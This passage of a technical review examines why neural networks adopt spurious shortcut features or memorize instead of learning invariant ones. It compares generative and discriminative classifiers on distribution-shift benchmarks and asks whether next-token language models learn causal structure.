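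The evidence for memorizing grows more slowly than N in this formula, so the switch comes later than in Marty and colleagues' model. If α were 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity would quadruple the number of steps before the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the time before the switch grew faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks had a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity, and memorized more. β depends on the network, even though the file compressors don't, so the theory can't predict when a new kind of network will switch.

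Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied networks that infer a linear rule from examples. Training used M different rules. With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first approached a general method, ridge regression, which works for any linear rule, and then specialized in the rules they had seen. To explain this, Carroll and colleagues borrowed a formula from Bayesian statistics, in which the learner prefers the solution that minimizes

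n × loss + λ log n

Here n is the number of examples and λ is roughly the number of parameters the solution actually uses. They estimated λ by perturbing the weights and measuring how quickly the loss rises.

The complexity penalty in this formula grows slowly with the amount of data. If specializing lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises λ by 100, it becomes the better choice at about 117,000 examples. If it lowers the loss by only 0.001, it becomes better only at about 1.4 million. The measurements broadly agreed with this account. The estimated λ of the specialized networks rose with the number of rules and overtook that of the general solution around the point where the temporary general phase appeared. Above 32 rules the estimate stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected.

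They also found that networks trained on 362 or more rules never left the general solution, although the formula predicts they eventually should. They could not tell whether the networks were too small, were trained too briefly, or follow a principle other than Bayesian inference. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, so short training may be part of the explanation. If some networks never switch, the upper end of the window would matter less in practice than the theory suggests.

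### Interference between features

Measurements made on one feature at a time could mislead if learning one feature slows the learning of another. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a small network. An input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, meaning it depends on whether they differ, and neither number alone gives any information about it. A third number, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a few examples.

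The network first learns the shortcut, exponentially fast. Once the shortcut gets most examples right, little error remains to drive further learning, so the network learns XOR only weakly. Without the shortcut, it can learn XOR from a number of examples that grows slightly faster than linearly in d. With a strong enough shortcut, after that many examples the network still classifies almost every ordinary example correctly and almost every exception incorrectly.

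This does not yet contradict the model of Marty and colleagues. Suppose XOR alone takes 1,000 examples to learn, and each of those labels takes about 1 bit to encode. A shortcut with 10 percent exceptions uses 0.47 extra bits per label, so the model predicts a switch only after about 2,100 examples. With 1 percent exceptions, the switch comes after about 12,000. The theorem covers shortcuts whose exceptions become ever rarer as d grows. These use very few extra bits, so the model also predicts that the shortcut will still be in use at 1,000 examples. The interference would be a problem for the model if it delayed the switch well beyond these points.

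LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays fixed, the network eventually learns XOR but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units. This fits the gradual switches in the digit experiment better than completely replacing one feature with another would.

The type of network and the length of training also matter. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and simple fully connected networks on parity functions of different sizes. The fully connected networks improved steadily with more examples. The transformers performed better with noisy features but poorly with complex ones, even when the complex features predicted the label perfectly and data were plentiful.

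With a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer more distinct examples could lower its accuracy. A transformer trained on 240,000 examples did worse than one trained on 8,000, despite being twice as wide and training for twice as many steps. Its accuracy on the training examples was also low, so it was learning too slowly, not overfitting. The effect weakened but did not disappear when Paren scaled the number of steps with the number of examples, so that the network saw each one about 320 times on average. The two kinds of network also differed in size, learning rate and regularization, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results show that a larger N does not always enable a network to learn a complex invariant feature. Marty and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training each network until it stopped improving.

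### Cheap environment cues in chest X-rays

In real data, the environment is often much easier to recognize than it is from the watermarks. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four sources, which they treated as four hospitals. They compared training on one hospital with training on two, and measured the lowest accuracy among four groups, the sick and the healthy patients of each of the two hospitals. Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included patients from that hospital.

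The likely reason is that diseases are more common in some of the collections than in others. Fluid in the lungs, for example, appears in 26 percent of the images in one and 1.2 percent in another. With no other information about an image, knowing which of these two collections it came from would save about 0.09 bits per label, or over 20,000 bits across the training images. The cue is also easy to find, since a network could tell one pair of hospitals from the other with 99.6 percent accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the groups where guessing from the hospital gives the right answer and fell for the others.

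These networks were pretrained on ordinary photographs. Marty and colleagues suggest that such pretraining favors robust features by shortening their description before training on the task begins. It may also shorten the description of cues to the environment. Compton and colleagues found that their disease detectors represented the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from training, although the same representations gave only 70 to 80 percent accuracy on disease.

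One remedy is to remove images until the disease is equally common in both hospitals, so that the hospital no longer predicts the label by itself. Training on the balanced pair did better than training on the unbalanced pair in 45 of the 47 cases, but in only 33 of those 45 did it also do better than training on a single hospital. These results show that a second environment can add a simple spurious cue as well as useful variety, but they do not test the window directly, because Compton and colleagues did not measure description lengths.

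### When the true model is the simplest that fits

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, consider a different case, in which many models fit the training environment equally well but disagree elsewhere. They assume that the true model is the simplest of these by some measure R, such as the sum of the squared weights. They also assume that P(label | input) is the same everywhere and only the inputs change. The learner minimizes

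average training loss + c × R(weights)

where c shrinks as the data grow.

In the constant-gap case, every other model that fits equally well is more complex than the true one by at least some fixed amount. Once the number of examples, n, is large enough, the excess loss in the new environment falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. A smaller gap makes learning harder, and halving it quadruples the part of the error bound that comes from the preference for simplicity.

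In the vanishing-gap case, other models that fit equally well may be almost as simple as the true one, but they must also be close to it:

distance from the true weights ≤ (difference in R)^τ, with τ at least 9

The error then falls roughly as n^(−1 + 2/(3τ)). With τ = 9, ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of about 8.4 instead of 10.

This condition is too strong for the case it is meant to cover. With τ = 9, a model whose weights differ from the true ones by a billionth would have to score at least 0.1 higher on R. Such a tiny change cannot raise the sum of the squared weights by that much unless the weights are enormous. A continuous family of solutions contains models arbitrarily close to the true one, and with any smooth R, some of them must break the condition. The result for a constant gap avoids this problem, but it does not apply directly to ordinary networks either. Swapping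 two hidden units changes neither the predictions nor the sum of the squared weights, so the gap is zero. Ge and colleagues discuss a similar example and expect that one could treat such equivalent models as a single model, but leave the proof to future work.

Ge and colleagues were motivated by a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. They trained it on circles with a light or dark background, a blue or red colour and a large or small size, but showed it only four of the eight combinations. It then produced good images of the other four. In a simpler version, a small network learned to copy the three coordinates of points near four corners of a cube, and it also copied points near the other four corners correctly. They then trained networks to copy correctly near the first four corners but give wrong answers near the others. These networks had larger weights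 than the one that copied correctly near all eight.

The comparison supports the assumption for this task, but Ge and colleagues chose the wrong answers themselves, and copying is about as simple as a rule can be. The four training combinations also vary each attribute separately. If every red circle had been small and every blue one large, a network could have treated colour and size as one attribute, and that rule might well have been simpler. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, several features determined the label perfectly, and the networks relied on the easiest one.

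The assumption covers only models that fit the training distribution as well as possible. In the digit scenario without watermarks, the colour rule is simpler than the digit rule but fits worse, so it is excluded. In the watermark scenario, the best-fitting model uses the watermark, so the invariant model is excluded, and more data does not change this.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) provides an independent check with language. Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims", in which the verb agrees with both its subject and the nearest noun. After "my zebra by the yaks", the two rules require different verb forms, and only agreement with the subject is correct English. The researchers wrote grammars for both rules and scored them by their simplicity and their fit to the training sentences. The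 networks learned the correct rule when its grammar scored higher, and failed to learn it on a less varied dataset where the other grammar scored higher.

The training objective also affected which rules networks learned. Ahuja and colleagues found that, across five tasks, networks consistently learned the correct kind of rule only when trained to predict every word of the text, including the input sentence. Networks trained to produce only the output often failed, although the same rules were available to them.

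## Comparisons of generative and discriminative classifiers

Training models to describe the whole input helped Ahuja and colleagues' transformers learn the correct rules, and it might also keep models from relying on shortcuts in other tasks. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested this on images and text by comparing discriminative models, which learn only P(label | input), with generative classifiers, which learn P(input | label) and then apply Bayes' rule.

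### How a generative classifier labels an input

For text, Li and colleagues use an autoregressive model, which predicts each word from the words before it. They put a label marker at the start of the text so that every prediction also depends on the label. To classify a comment, they run the model once with each label and add up the bits needed to encode the words. If the comment takes 400 bits with the label "toxic" and 403 with "harmless", and both labels are equally common, the comment is 2³ = 8 times as likely to be toxic as harmless.

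For images, the generative classifier is a diffusion model. During training, the network receives an image with random noise added, together with the image's label, and learns to predict the noise. To classify a new image, the classifier adds noise to it many times and measures the network's average error under each label. This error roughly tracks the number of bits needed to encode the image, so the classifier chooses the label with the lowest error.

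### What each loss rewards

A discriminative loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. Suppose two kinds of bird are equally common, the background matches the kind of bird in 95 percent of photographs, and the bird's appearance always identifies its kind. Once a network gives the correct label a probability of 99 percent in the matching photographs, each of them has a loss of only 0.014 bits. The gradient with respect to the label's score has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.01, so these photographs hardly change the network. The exceptions still have a high loss, but a large network can memorize them instead of learning to recognize birds. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) points out that networks rely on shortcuts even when, as in this example, the best predictor for the training data would not need them.

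A generative loss depends on how well the model describes the whole image. A model that describes backgrounds well but birds badly needs many extra bits for every photograph, so training keeps improving its description of birds, whether or not they match their backgrounds.

A generative model gains no more than a discriminative model by connecting the bird with the label. Suppose the generative model already predicts the background from the label, and the bird from the background. Predicting the bird from the label as well would save 0.29 bits per photograph, the same amount a discriminative model would save by using the bird in addition to the background. Any advantage of the generative model must therefore come from how training proceeds. It has to represent birds anyway, which may make the connection with the label easier to learn.

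Li and colleagues measured the gradients on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradient soon vanished, and the minority group's decayed later. In the generative model, the two gradients stayed similar and rose slightly. This fits the explanation, but they note that a generative gradient never vanishes for a single example, because the model could always make that example more probable. A large gradient is therefore weak evidence that the model is still learning about the label.

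### Results on five benchmarks

Besides Waterbirds and CivilComments, Li and colleagues used three image datasets. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person is blond, and very few of the men are blond. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. FMoW contains satellite images, and its test images come from a different period than its training images. The shifted accuracy in the table is for the new hospital in Camelyon17 and for the worst group in the other four datasets.

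| Benchmark | Standard, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Standard, shifted data | Best discriminative, shifted data | Generative, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

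The discriminative methods included ordinary training and three alternatives. One trains a deliberately biased network to find examples to emphasize when training a second network. Another trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples the first misclassified. The third samples each class equally often.

The generative classifier did best on shifted data in all five cases, but its lead varied a lot. On CelebA it beat class balancing by only half a point, and on CivilComments its lead came with a loss of almost 11 points on familiar comments. The discriminative results are also lower than they could be. Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch, and their standard network got only 32.2 percent of the worst Waterbirds group right, compared with 60.0 percent for Sagawa and colleagues' network. Li and colleagues also chose all settings by accuracy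 on familiar data. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, note that the method that copies misclassified examples needs a validation set with labelled biases to work properly. Li and colleagues' choice is still reasonable, because in practice nobody knows the shift in advance.

On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifier was about as accurate under distribution shift as one would expect of a discriminative model with the same in-distribution accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments it was more accurate than that, which is better evidence that it relies on different features. The same may be true on Camelyon17, but the results there were noisy.

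### Controls

In the most informative control, also on CivilComments, Li and colleagues moved the label marker to the end of the text, so the model learned to predict the comment first and then the label. This model still had to describe the whole input, but it classified only 35.4 percent of the worst group correctly. The same network got 35.7 percent when trained to predict only the label, and 61.4 percent with the label at the start. In this test, describing the whole input helped only when the description depended on the label.

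Model size does not explain the results either. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative image network has 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. For text, the standard discriminative model was larger than the generative one.

The diffusion model also works on images compressed by a network that had learned from other data. When Li and colleagues replaced this network with a simple linear method fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4 to 61.7 percent, still far above the discriminative models. Accuracy on the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 90.8 to 93.8 percent. Finally, they trained a discriminative network on 1.2 million labelled photographs before training it on CelebA, which helped but did not close most of the gap.

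### When each approach wins

To find out when generative classifiers do better, Li and colleagues studied artificial data with two classes. A core feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with standard deviation σ. A spurious feature equals B in one class and −B in the other, except in 10 percent of examples, where its sign is flipped. About a thousand other features contain only noise.

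The discriminative method was logistic regression. With more features than examples, many sets of weights classify the training data perfectly, and gradient descent finds the one that leaves the widest margin between the classes. This solution can use the spurious feature for most examples and use the noise to memorize the exceptions. The generative method was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell curve to each class. With σ = 0.15, LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression gave that feature substantial weight until it had thousands of examples.

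With σ = 0.6, however, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. LDA models the spurious feature, which has only two values, as a bell curve and therefore gives it too much weight. With unlimited data, LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance. At σ = 0.15, the core feature then typically contributes 89 to the score and the spurious feature 4.4, so the core feature determines the classification in nearly every case. At σ = 0.6, the contributions are 5.6 and 4.4, and LDA gets only about 63 percent of the exceptions right, compared with about 84 percent for logistic regression. A poor model of the inputs can therefore make a generative classifier less accurate.

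With 32 training examples, LDA did better on both familiar and shifted data when the noise features were large, and logistic regression did better on both when they were small. In between, if the spurious feature was strong, logistic regression did better on familiar data and LDA on shifted data. Li and colleagues place Waterbirds and FMoW in the region where LDA did better on both, and CelebA and CivilComments in the region where the better method depended on the data. But they did so after seeing the results, and B and the noise are hard to determine for a photograph, so the analysis cannot yet predict which approach suits a new dataset.

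They conclude that generative classifiers rely most on the features that agree with the label most consistently. This helps only if the invariant feature is the more consistent one. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, colour is more consistent than shape, so a generative classifier should rely on colour too.

### Later tests and costs

Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, repeated three of the comparisons, using transformers for both kinds of classifier. They added autoregressive models that predict an image patch by patch, either row by row or in random orders whose scores they average. Their larger models had these accuracies on shifted data:

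| Benchmark | Standard discriminative | Diffusion | Row by row | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 53.8% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 76.3% |
| CelebA | 35.9% | 59.6% | 59.4% | 63.9% |
| FMoW | 14.0% | 27.4% | 18.9% | 27.3% |

The diffusion model still led on CelebA and FMoW but not on Camelyon17, where the order of prediction mattered more than whether the model was generative. Li and colleagues' standard network reached 78.3 percent on Camelyon17, higher than any model in this table, so the type of network also matters a great deal.

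Sudakov and colleagues also compared generative classifiers with DINOv2, a stronger discriminative baseline that first learns features without labels. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, DINOv2 scored 82.7 percent, the random-order model 81.3 and the diffusion model 77.2. On ImageNet-R, one of the shifted test sets, DINOv2 scored 48.6 percent, the random-order model 53.0 and the diffusion model 40.2. The diffusion model's advantage over ordinary discriminative training therefore does not always hold against better discriminative methods.

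Averaging the probabilities over the random orders gives a more exact estimate of the image's probability, and therefore of its code length, than averaging their logarithms, but it lowered classification accuracy from 81.3 to 76.0 percent. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because they trained the model on the average of the logarithms.

Generative classifiers also require a lot of computation. A diffusion model needs 100 to 250 network evaluations per label, so classifying an image with 1,000 possible labels can take 250,000 evaluations, while a discriminative network needs one. The random-order model is up to 25 times faster than diffusion but still needs one evaluation per label for each order.

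For text, the results are mixed even without a shift. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained classifiers from scratch on nine datasets. With 12 layers, generative models did better than a discriminative one when labelled examples were scarce. With all the data, the autoregressive classifier was less accurate than the discriminative one and more sensitive to noise. The autoregressive classifier lost a tenth of its score when 38 percent of the words were missing, compared with 51 percent for the discriminative model and 54 percent for a text diffusion model.

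### Using more features and recovering mechanisms

Li and colleagues found evidence that generative training leads a classifier to use more of its input features, but they did not test whether it recovers causal mechanisms. P(input | label) is a mechanism only if the label causes the input. In CivilComments, people read each comment and then judged whether it was toxic, so the text causes the label and P(text | label) runs against the causal direction. The generative classifier still did better on the worst group, so its advantage does not require the label to cause the input.

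Even when the generative direction matches the causal direction, a single network that models P(image | label) may not separate the mechanism for the bird from the mechanism for the background. One could test this by changing only the backgrounds and measuring how many new images the model needs to adapt, as Bengio and colleagues did with two variables.

Generative models can also learn spurious links and even strengthen them. Ciranni and colleagues trained a diffusion model on Waterbirds. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators found a stronger link between birds and backgrounds in the generated images than in the training images. Li and colleagues' classifier had its largest lead on the same dataset. The two findings are compatible, because a model may hardly ever generate a waterbird on land and still assign such a photograph a higher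 probability under "waterbird" than under "landbird".

Part of the strengthening comes from guidance, a common technique for generating images that exaggerates the label's effect on the model's predictions. Roos and colleagues found that the same trained model could weaken a spurious link at low guidance and strengthen it at high guidance. But guidance cannot be the whole explanation. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues trained models on CelebA without any labels. Women make up 58 percent of the training images, and deeper networks overproduced them by as much as 13 percentage points. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) reports that spurious correlations in artificial training data also strongly affected a standard diffusion model's predictions.

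### Next-token prediction

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text from many writers, periods and subjects. One can think of each source as an environment. The total loss on new text during training is a prequential code length. Reusing regularities would shorten this code, so Liang and colleagues suggest that language models may have to learn algorithmic causality. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, similarly hypothesize that varied text teaches a model reusable structures.

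Chen and colleagues tested this with grammatical transformations, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, each type of transformation changed the internal representation of a sentence in a characteristic way, and the changes grew during training. The researchers then trained a larger model, LLaMA3-8B, on some pairs of transformations and tested it on new pairs. It rarely produced exactly the right sentence unless it received the intermediate step. This suggests that the model had learned something about each transformation but could not freely recombine them. However, the experiment used only about 500 examples of each pair.

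*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) gives more direct evidence of separate parts. In it, a transformer represents its beliefs about two interacting agents in different parts of its internal state. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence changed the predictions almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. So a next-token model can learn to represent two factors separately, at least on data with a known structure.

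Newton's law of gravitation is a very short description of all the planets' orbits, but one transformer predicted them accurately without finding it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that when researchers trained this model further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that forces did not emerge in the model's internal representations even with 20 billion tokens of training data. These models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the results may not carry over to those.

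Some evidence for causal learning depends on what counts as an intervention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) extracts a causal graph from a transformer by measuring how sensitive its predictions are to each input. These sensitivities closely matched the effects of changing the inputs. But changing the model's inputs does not change the system that generated the data, so the match shows what the predictions depend on, which may not be what causes the outcome. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) also extracts a causal graph from a transformer, by treating its attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, as a linear causal model.

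*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) argues that next-token training can favour non-causal predictors. In its artificial data, a variable's causes determine its value, except that its sign flips 10 percent of the time. One of the variable's effects copies its sign, but also flips 10 percent of the time. If this effect comes earlier in the sequence and has the sign that the causes predict, the chance that the variable has flipped falls to about 1 percent. If the effect has the opposite sign, the chance rises to 50 percent. The best next-token predictor therefore uses the effect as well as the causes, and more data or a larger model does not change this. Presenting causes before effects in training removes the incentive, but it does not teach the model to ignore an effect that appears before the variable in a later test.

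A false hint such as "the answer is 42" in a mathematics problem works in the same way, because a stated answer is normally an effect of the correct one. Arpit trained a model to give the same answer when such hints or irrelevant sentences were added, which raised its accuracy on altered problems from 60.0 to 70.6 percent. For the artificial data, Arpit also proved that the smallest circuit that computes the best predictor under this objective uses only the variable's direct causes. The simplest predictor is the causal one here, but only after the training objective has made the non-causal inputs useless.
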